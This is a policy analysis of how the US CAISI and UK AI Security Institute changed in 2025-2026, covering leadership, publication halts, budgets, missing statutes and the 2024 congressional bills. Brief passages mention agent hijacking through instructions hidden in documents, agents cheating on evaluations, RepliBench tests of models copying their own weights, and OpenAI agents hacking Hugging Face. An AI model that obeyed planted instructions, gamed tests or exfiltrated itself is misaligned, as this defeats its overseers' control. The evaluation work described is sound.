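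In April 2026 the White House made CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, resign after four days. Burns was a former researcher at Anthropic, which was on bad terms with the administration. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had in effect blacklisted the company in February, after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall* cites the Washington Post's account that the White House acted when it realised where Burns had worked. Commerce replaced him the same month with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

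In May Commerce took down an announcement that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials wanted the announcement removed until they had finished an executive order on AI. Removing it would not cancel a contract, and there is no report that any of the three companies withdrew.

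Trump signed the order around the start of June. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve CAISI's powers. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI, less than two years after Biden's memorandum had put the institute at the centre of testing.

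Straight Arrow News reports that later in June, Commerce made Anthropic block foreign users from its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before, and Fall held technical meetings with the company, but the results had little effect on the decision. Commerce lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that Commerce was a named participant and CAISI was not.

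Fall confirmed his resignation on 20 July. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public reason for it. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, also became acting head of CAISI and still held both jobs in November.

This account of the rest of the year comes mostly from Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the agency that in the autumn CAISSI's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its head is Jay Clayton,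 the director of national intelligence, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. No one has reported that the centre now answers to the Force, though that would be a natural guess.

### What stopped in June 2026, and for how long

The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's page at that time listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported halt. Both can be true only if the halt was narrower or shorter than the headlines suggest.

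The instruction on publishing model assessments dates from early June at the latest, since Hsiao (2026) relayed the story on 10 June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The Journal's sources tied the instruction to a period in which officials were carrying out the order, and said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July as *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Six days later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released the Friday before. The pause in publication therefore lasted about six weeks.

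What happened after 23 July is less clear. Congress began asking questions in August, which makes more sense if the reports had stopped a second time, or if members wanted reports that had never reappeared. Both July assessments cover Chinese models that anyone can download, so officials may have allowed these and held back assessments of American ones. But the report on GLM-5.2 also gives scores for named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so officials were not suppressing every figure on American models in July. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so choosing between these explanations is a guess.

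The centre stopped publishing test results regularly, probably in late July, but it has continued to issue guidance, and in October it published its practices for handling AI incidents. The claim that it "stopped publishing its research" is too broad in any case.

### The actual work

Tests from before and after the change of government make the best comparison. In late 2024 the US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results. The tests covered biological capability, cyber capability, and software and AI development. Software and AI development is relevant to loss of control, because a model that can do AI research unaided might help build successors that no one has checked.

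CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a full record of what the staff were testing in July 2026, and much of it concerns cyber capability. One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores it on how powerful an attack it can build. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available marks, against 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The joint test of Kimi K3 went further. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the two institutes had the model attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This is catastrophic-risk work by any reasonable definition, and nothing suggests that it has shrunk.

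The biological part of the GLM-5.2 assessment is thinner. Staff put sensitive biological questions to the model and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail, but did not score the answers for accuracy. GLM-5.2 answered more readily than the American models, but the test does not show whether its answers would get anyone closer to a weapon. None of the benchmarks deals with chemical weapons, although they are on Lutnick's list.

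The assessment also does not test for loss of control. It does test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and tries to make an AI agent follow them. The US AISI was already studying this in January 2025, and the work continued after the institute was renamed. Loss of control concerns an agent that obeys no one, so hijacking, in which the agent obeys the attacker, is a different problem. A post on CAISI's research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations is closer to loss of control, and the October practices are closer still.

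The published reports may not be representative of CAISI's work. CAISI can publish what it likes about a model that anyone can download, but a test of an unreleased American model involves a company's secrets, and detailed findings about biological weapons could help someone build them. CAISI also seems to have kept working with American developers. For the GLM-5.2 report, staff tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off. The public versions have them switched on, so the developers must have given CAISI special access.

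Transformer found a reason for doubt in the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, in which the developers credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have looked less hard, had fewer people looking, or given its findings to the government instead.

Some of the added work has little to do with danger from AI. The GLM-5.2 report records Z.ai's stock market flotation, its revenue of $105 million in 2025 and its growth in market value from $7 billion to $65 billion. It also ranks the model against American ones in mathematics and software engineering. Such comparisons help a government that wants to know who is ahead, but they take staff time.

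The institute has therefore moved away from part of its founding purpose. It no longer has a mandate to work with civil society or on labelling AI-made content, and it now studies foreign competitors. This change has lasted more than a year and shows up in its published work, so it meets the definition of mission drift. Among its catastrophic-risk functions, cyber testing has continued at full strength, as far as outsiders can tell. For biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control, too little is public to establish either drift or continuity, and the main evidence for continuity is Transformer's two anonymous sources.

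### Staff and money

Congress has kept the institute's annual appropriation at $10 million, so a budget cut cannot explain the changes. But the institute's list of tasks has grown, which leaves less money for each. Its assessments of Chinese models, which were not a separate goal in the 2024 vision, drew on much the same money as its tests of American models. Unless the staff became much more productive, the institute must have cut back some other work, and the published record does not show which.

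The technical staff have been more stable than the directors. In mid-2026 Christiano, who had founded a nonprofit devoted to keeping advanced AI under human control, still worked there as head of AI safety, a year after Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name. Transformer calls the staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But there are few of them, and the British institute has more than three times as many people. The Associated Press reported departures by November but gave no number. If Christiano and a handful of colleagues left, the work on loss of control could end even if nobody decided to end it.

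Four people have led the institute since January 2025, one of them for four days and one as a second job, and it has had no permanent director since July. An acting director can keep the existing tests running, but finds it harder to start a new line of research or argue with the White House over a report.

### Independence

The institute was never independent in law. It is an office inside NIST, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", and under Biden it also took its priorities from the president. By custom, however, political officials mostly let scientists at NIST, a measurement agency, choose the tests and write up the results.

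That distance shrank sharply in 2026. Within about two months, White House officials removed a director, had an announcement taken down and halted publication, and by November they reportedly had the staff reporting to them as well. The same administration had renamed the institute the year before, and none of these decisions required changing Lutnick's list of tasks. Obernolte and Carson spoke before any of this happened, so the case that little has changed is weakest here.

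The Associated Press reports that some people see an advantage in the new arrangement, because a centre closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. Their argument has some force, given that CAISI's tests had so little influence when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June. An office with access to decision-makers might have more effect than one with more freedom but no such access.

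Critics reply that the centre's findings would then reach the public only when they suited the White House. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials were treating model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy. An episode that autumn supports him. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the national cyber director's office declined to hand over key documents about the government's voluntary testing scheme, after reaching an agreement in September with the nonprofit that had sued for them.

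No one has reported that an official changed a finding or forbade a test. If that happened, the loss of independence would become mission drift in the catastrophic-risk functions. Because few assessments are published, people outside the government might not learn of it until a staff member left and talked.

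## What changed at the British institute, and the law that was promised

A new administration renamed the American institute. In Britain the governing party changed in July 2024, but the institute kept its name and its chair for another seven months. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025, one month after his department announced that it intended to found the institute in statute. Labour had adopted the institute and promised it a firmer legal basis before changing it, so the usual account, in which a new government takes advantage of the missing statute to undo its predecessor's work, fits Britain badly.

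### The promise of a statute

Labour first promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its manifesto for the 2024 election, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. The new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which announces the laws ministers plan. Parliament could have regulated these companies without founding the institute in statute, and vice versa.

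Soon after taking office, Kyle assured executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta that the promised bill would concentrate on large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, according to eWeek. The bill would also have turned the institute into an "arm's length government body". Ministers fund an arm's-length body but do not run it from day to day, and it normally has its own board and chief executive. Kyle's plan would therefore have given the institute some independence as well as a legal basis.

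The government made its most definite promise in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January 2025. The plan responded to recommendations that Starmer had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Clifford's 23rd recommendation was to keep growing the institute and its research on model evaluation, foundational safety and societal resilience. Ministers agreed, promised to consult on a law about the critical risks of the next generation of models, and wrote that the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". They gave spring 2025 as the timeline.

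These dates weaken the exposure claim. Kyle renamed the institute on 14 February. Even if the government had kept to its timetable, no statute would have been in force to stop him. His department would have drafted the bill after he had chosen the word "security" and rewritten the remit, so a 2025 statute would probably have written the new mission into law instead of the old one.

### What Kyle dropped, added and kept

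Kyle changed the British institute's name and written mandate on the same day. These are two of the five headings used for the American institute; the others are work, staff and money, and independence.

The Conservatives launched the institute in 2023 to examine all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme case of humanity losing control. In the institute's founding paper, the government also raised AI's effect on jobs and the danger that it would concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands.

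Kyle cut the social end of that range. His department said in its announcement, reproduced in ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle told the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in the department were dealing with those subjects. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

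Kyle added crime to the institute's work and strengthened its links with defence. A new criminal misuse team would look for ways to stop abusers using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning those that could help with weapons as well as with medicine or industry. Kyle also told the institute's staff to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer had published the parameters.

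Kyle kept loss of control among the institute's concerns, which is the clearest difference from the American case. He ended his letter with a warning from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that the government could not ignore such risks. Less than four months later, Lutnick's task list for CAISI mentioned covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

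Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", although the same announcement dropped bias as a subject and added a team. Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. The early tests mostly support Hogarth. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, describes tests of public models in four areas, none of them about bias: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Kyle seems to have dropped a subject that was prominent in the institute's remit but marginal in its testing.

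He said the change matched what the public expected of such a body. Diplomacy is another possible explanation. eWeek's report mentions the change alongside the Paris AI summit earlier that week, where US Vice President J.D. Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" and Britain declined to sign the joint statement. The British government denied that it had refused in order to align with the United States. Britain dropped the word "safety" almost four months before the Americans did, so Kyle was not copying them, though he may have guessed what they wanted to hear. MPs would have faced the same pressure if Kyle had needed them to amend a statute.

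### The catastrophic-risk work since the renaming

Cyber testing has clearly grown. The institute measures the length of the tasks a model can complete unaided, based on how long a human expert would need. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, staff first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 they put the doubling time at under five months, and reported that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. In July the institute and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together.

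The institute has also kept its access to unreleased models. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told MPs in May 2026 that it was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. In October the institute's scientists were evaluating the newest generation of models after work with developers and the American government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

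There is also good evidence that the institute kept working on loss of control. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, its researchers published RepliBench, a set of loss-of-control tests that measure whether an AI agent could copy itself to other computers. The tests split the job into steps, such as getting hold of the model's own parameters and paying for computing power. The institute wrote in its first Frontier AI Trends Report that leading models' success rate on tests of this kind had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. These are simplified steps in a controlled setting, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could escape in practice.

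Ministers' interest in the subject was less steady. In February 2026 Narayan told a committee of MPs and peers that international discussion had moved from "abstract, very long-term questions" to the harms people experience now, which he called a "very helpful shift" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's agents then hacked into Hugging Face, and in October he was preparing Britain for serious incidents with autonomous agents.

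There is no sign that the institute reduced its work on loss of control that winter, though staff who followed the minister's mood could easily have done so. Narayan's remark was about diplomacy, so it may never have reached the institute as an instruction. In the same session he praised a fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

The public record on biological and chemical risk is thinner. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a government minister in the Lords, listed it among the institute's research areas, along with cyber, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Her list matches the test areas of 2024, except that crime replaces safeguards. Much of the new money is going elsewhere. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, lists £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity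 Lab. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Narayan calls the lab "a major new global institution". The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, a different job from checking whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Ministers could later decide that one body should do both.

The British institute's mission has drifted somewhat at the edges, as it took on crime and dropped bias. Its work on catastrophic risks has continued in cyber and loss of control, and probably in biology too. The institute had no statute during this time, and two Labour prime ministers each changed something about it.

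### Staff and money

In May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical staff. By October 2026 it had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). With that much growth, the institute did not have to take people from its older work to staff the criminal misuse team, though nobody outside the institute knows how many researchers work on each subject.

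The government also announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Published comparisons put the British institute's budget at six, eight or ten times the American one, which is officially $10 million a year. The disagreement is hard to settle because the new money adds to an existing budget, and neither AFP nor techUK says how many years it covers.

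The new money, at least, can be compared on its own with the American budget. The table uses an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Years the £120 million covers | Extra money per year | In dollars | Multiple of the American $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 million | $160 million | 16 |
| 2 | £60 million | $80 million | 8 |
| 3 | £40 million | $53 million | 5 |
| 4 | £30 million | $40 million | 4 |

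Two or three years is a reasonable guess, because the day-to-day departmental budgets that ministers set in 2025 run to March 2029. If the older comparisons were right before the new money arrived, three years of it would raise the ratio from between six and ten to between 11 and 15.

Both figures are imperfect measures, because the British institute gives grants to outside researchers and the American $10 million leaves out NIST's other spending on AI, which can support the same work. But even spread over four years, the increase alone comes to twice the $20 million a year that H.R. 9363 would authorize for the American centre. Ministers provided this money because they wanted the British institute to grow, though no founding law required them to. They could reduce it at the next spending review, when the Treasury resets departments' budgets.

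### Defence partners and distance from government

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the technology industry, objected to the defence partnership when Kyle announced it. She saw it as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that such systems are dangerous in themselves, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. Her main worry was that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would make them look ready when they were not. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

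Kyle's announcement gave her some support. On the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A different team, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated it, but the department that tested Anthropic's models was now also working with the company to find uses for them. The relationship deepened in 2026 with a new biosecurity initiative that, according to techUK, will get up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has reported that this affected a test result. An arm's-length institute would still have been part of the same government, but its evaluators would not have answered to the minister who made the deals.

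The reply is that a body inside government has access and influence that an outside one would lack. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan defended building scientific capability "inside government" so that officials could understand AI systems as they developed. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The people who know most about nerve agents or attacks on power grids work for the state, and because some of what they know is classified, they cannot share all of it with a charity or a university.

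The best evidence for this reply is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute published on 30 November 2026. Its directors, Nate Burnikell and Sunak's former AI adviser Henry de Zoete, warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

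Few research bodies could get that response from a prime minister, and the American institute's position that month was very different. But the British institute's influence depended on Burnham's agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that he asked the institute to publish the letter. A prime minister who disliked the warning could have kept it private. Both institutes are about equally exposed to this kind of control, so the difference between them in 2026 came from what each government wanted the public to hear.

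### What became of the promised law

Kyle did not mention a statutory body in his letter of 24 February 2025. That month the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and no bill appeared that spring.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", which means that a financial regulator would deal with a bank's AI and a medical regulator with a hospital's. She did not mention the institute. In October a peer asked whether ministers would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd described its research and repeated the phrase about the point of use. Neither minister withdrew or repeated the promise of January 2025.

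MPs tried again in May 2026. Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release tests had not stopped Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the AI bill was. Narayan answered that the government had delivered 75 percent of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government's response to that plan had included the statutory body.

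After the incidents with OpenAI's agents over the summer, the government updated the Commons on AI on 7 September. It announced a team to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, but still no bill on frontier AI. The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government thought a ban was not the "right approach" and would not support it, though it was considering narrower measures on national security. Backbenchers' bills seldom become law without the government's help.

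Ministers have preferred to add AI to laws they were already making. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal content, but by mid-October they had not used this power, according to Rough. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said it would also look at AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for services such as hospitals and utilities. Officials are considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. This would bring loss of control into British legislation for the first time, but as a danger to essential services, and it would not oblige anyone to test models for it.

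Narayan promised in his speech that day to "legislate wherever necessary", and compared the task with the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He argued that expertise matters as much as law. The example also supports his critics, because the inspectors of 1833 got their posts and powers from an act of Parliament.

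Burnham gave evidence to the committee on 30 November. His office's account mentions the cyber bill and a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on AI that he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It does not mention an AI bill or a statute for the institute. Nearly two years after ministers declared their intention, the institute's legal basis had not changed since it opened.

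### Who wants a statute, and for what

People in Britain who call for a law give several reasons, but hardly any worry that a minister will change the institute's mission.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises the institute's work but points out that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation. A developer can keep quiet about an incident, and nobody can act if the developer and the institute disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the bill would create a regulator with legal powers to pause risky training, delay or prohibit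 a release, and suspend a service.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, wants an AI bill for a different reason. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a bill and a new regulator to protect people from discrimination, invasions of privacy and harms for which they have no remedy. These are close to the subjects that Kyle took away from the institute. The committee complains that the law on them is patchy and that no single body coordinates it, so it does not think other regulators have filled the gap. The deadline for a government reply has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

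In a Lords debate in June, a peer asked for general principles such as transparency and accountability to be put into law (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a law would apply to AI across the economy and could leave out the institute.

ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with extinction risk from AI, wants to make the institute an independent regulator with powers to enforce safety standards. It argues that the government has already promised the move "from advisory to statutory body". This slightly overstates the promise. In January 2025 ministers said that the institute would have a statute, but not that it would regulate anyone, so a statutory research body with no power over companies would have kept that promise.

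There are reasons to legislate slowly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but notes that safety standards and the science of the risks are still young. It describes a debate over whether to act soon or wait for a later bill, perhaps giving ministers temporary powers in the meantime. Ministers can also argue that legislation could reduce the AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models. Developers now grant that access by consent, and might show less to an organisation that could fine them or block a launch. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the institute as delicately balancing its dealings with the AI powers against louder calls for regulation.

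The business committee would keep the institute separate from the regulator, so that its scientists can go on working with companies while another body enforces the rules. This is probably the better design for access. But Parliament could then pass the whole bill and still leave the institute as a Cabinet Office team whose remit a minister can rewrite by letter. Under the committee's plan, the institute would supply the technical evidence ministers use to decide which risks to accept. Its catastrophic-risk work would be better protected than it is now only if the bill also named the tests behind that evidence.

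## The American bills of 2024 and why they failed

Members of the US Congress introduced two bills in 2024 to give the American institute a founding statute, while no British government has published such a bill for its own institute. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 4178) in April. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) in September. A committee in each chamber approved its bill by voice vote, and large AI companies supported both. Neither bill had reached a vote of the full chamber when that Congress ended in January 2025, so both lapsed.

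Supporters hoped a statute would make the institute's position more secure. In *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, Tsalidis and Klein (2024) compared the two bills for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. They wrote that either bill would let the US AISI take on longer research projects "without fear of losing executive authorization". But the bills differed greatly in the tests they mentioned.

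### The two bills side by side

The table compares the Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), as the Commerce Committee approved it, with the House bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), as its sponsors introduced it.

| Subject | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
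| Founding duty | NIST "shall" establish it within 90 days | NIST "shall" establish it if Congress provides the money |
| Testing models | The institute "shall" assess AI systems, in general terms | The center "may" evaluate capabilities |
| Chemical, biological, nuclear and offensive cyber risk | Only in a separate testbed programme, which NIST and the Energy Department would run together | No mention |
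| Loss of human control | No mention in the institute's functions or the testbed programme | No mention |
| Funding | None authorized | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Sunset clause | Seven years for the testbeds, none for the institute | Six years for the whole center |
| Limits on its powers | No new enforcement powers; only the institute may see a company's confidential material | No new enforcement powers; no agency may use what a company shares to regulate that company |

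### The Senate bill

Cantwell and Young's first draft gave the institute a broad research programme. The institute's functions began with measurement research into "system and model safety" and included "regular benchmarking and capability evaluations". The draft defined red-teaming as a search for problems such as "harmful outputs" and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which is broad enough to cover a model that resists its operators. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) also lists a director's post and the power to hire full-time staff.

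In July the two senators replaced this draft with a shorter one, printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024). It shortened the definition of red-teaming to "structured adversarial testing efforts" and left out the director. It also had the institute write best practices for "reliable and secure development" instead of guidelines for "safe development". In the approved section on the institute, the word "safety" appears only in the names of the institute and its consortium. Cantwell was negotiating the text with Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, the day before the vote, so some of these cuts may have been concessions to him.

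The mission that remained was to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems". The institute had seven functions under this heading:

- assess AI systems, using information that is public or that companies volunteer
- support red-teaming, and build test facilities with allied countries
- publish tools for protecting AI systems from physical attacks and cyber-attacks
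- help companies fix the weaknesses that testers find
- develop ways to label and detect AI-made content
- develop metrics and methods for testing
- work with its counterparts abroad

Most of these correspond to tasks the US AISI already had, and the section never mentions chemical or biological weapons. Tsalidis and Klein objected to verbs such as "supporting" and "coordinating". They wanted the institute to have the capacity to run its own tests, because companies are unlikely to run some tests in-house.

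The institute "shall" carry out all these functions, but a commerce secretary could have met the duty to assess AI systems by assessing almost any system for almost anything. The section is more precise about the consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups that supports the institute. NIST would have had to establish it within 180 days, consult it every quarter and report to Congress each year on what its members contributed. A court could have enforced these deadlines much more easily than the general duty to assess AI systems. In effect, the Senate bill would have protected civil society's place in the institute better than it protected the weapons tests.

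The next section of the bill contains the weapons tests. It would create a programme of AI testbeds, which are facilities for controlled, repeatable tests. The energy secretary and the under secretary who runs NIST would direct it together. They "shall prioritize assessments by identifying security vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence systems", including "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities" and "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, critical infrastructure, and energy-security threats or hazards". They would also have to consider whether their tests suit models trained on biological sequences such as DNA, because these models could help someone create a pandemic or a biological weapon. This is the strongest language on catastrophic risk in either bill. It requires the programme to prioritize specific dangers, and it gives testers access to classified facilities at the national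 laboratories, which hold much of the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

The programme had several weak points:

- The duty fell on two officials jointly, so a commerce secretary could leave the weapons work to the Energy Department's laboratories and give the institute none of it.
- The officials "shall" develop tests but only "may" use the government's computers and laboratories to run them.
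- Developers would take part only if they wanted to.
- NIST would normally have to reimburse the Energy Department for the use of its laboratories, and the bill authorized no money to do so.

The bill does not include loss of control in either the institute's functions or the testbed programme. The closest phrase is "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", which would cover a model that can carry out a cyber-attack unaided, but not one that ignores a shutdown command. A later part of the bill lists "safety and controls for artificial intelligence applications" among many possible subjects for government prize competitions, along with microelectronics and fentanyl detection at the border.

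The bill would have raised from 15 to 30 the number of technical experts whom NIST can hire outside the normal process. The institute could still have hired other people in the ordinary way. Tsalidis and Klein seem to have misread the clause as capping the institute's staff at 30, which they called extremely restrictive.

Tsalidis and Klein were right to criticise the bill's secrecy clause. It let a company decide which of its material was confidential, and only that company and the institute could then see it. They wanted an exception so that the institute could warn the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security about threats to national security.

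### The House bill

The House bill had already left "safety" out of the institute's name. Obernolte and Lieu proposed the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability in September 2024, under Biden and nine months before Lutnick announced CAISI. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, introduced the bill with them. According to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), eight of the bill's eleven co-sponsors were Democrats. So the 2025 name change doesn't show that the institute lost the word "safety" because it had no statute, since Congress might well have removed the word by law.

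The House bill left "safety" out of the center's name but kept it in the center's purposes, repeating the phrase "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" throughout. The Senate bill had the word in the institute's name but not in its functions. Tsalidis and Klein preferred the Senate's name because it matched those of institutes abroad, but thought the House bill's mission was broader and more focused on safety.

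The House bill listed most of the center's work as optional. The key sentence contains a drafting error, referring to "activities of the Center, which the Center may include the following". It presumably meant that the center's work may include activities such as evaluating "the capabilities and limitations of artificial intelligence" and researching ways to reduce misuse. A commerce secretary could have dropped all of these activities without breaking the law.

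A separate paragraph contains five requirements that NIST "shall" carry out. Three concern the use of existing resources and the avoidance of duplicated work. The other two are about risk:

- Support research on risks "across several timescales, including demonstrable safety risks".
- Assess scenarios in which AI could "create risks for economic or national security".

Lutnick later told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks, which the House bill gave only as one example of the risks to study. The bill's phrase "across several timescales" would easily cover research on loss of control, and is the closest either bill came to requiring it. But a single university grant could have met the requirement, and the bill does not mention chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risk.

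The House bill included a scientific integrity clause that the Senate bill's section on the institute lacked. It would have extended to the center an existing law meant to stop federal agencies from suppressing or distorting research findings, and let staff and members of the public report violations anonymously. The clause is relevant to 2026, when White House officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. It would not have required the center to publish its findings, but it would have given scientists a way to complain if an official altered a result.

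The most contested clause would have barred any federal, state, local or tribal agency from using the information a company shared with NIST to regulate that company. If a test showed that a model could help make a nerve agent, no regulator could have acted against the developer because of that test. Tsalidis and Klein called the bar "highly risky" and wanted it removed even if Congress accepted the rest of the bill. The argument for the clause is that developers might otherwise share less with NIST, and British ministers can make the same argument for keeping their institute voluntary.

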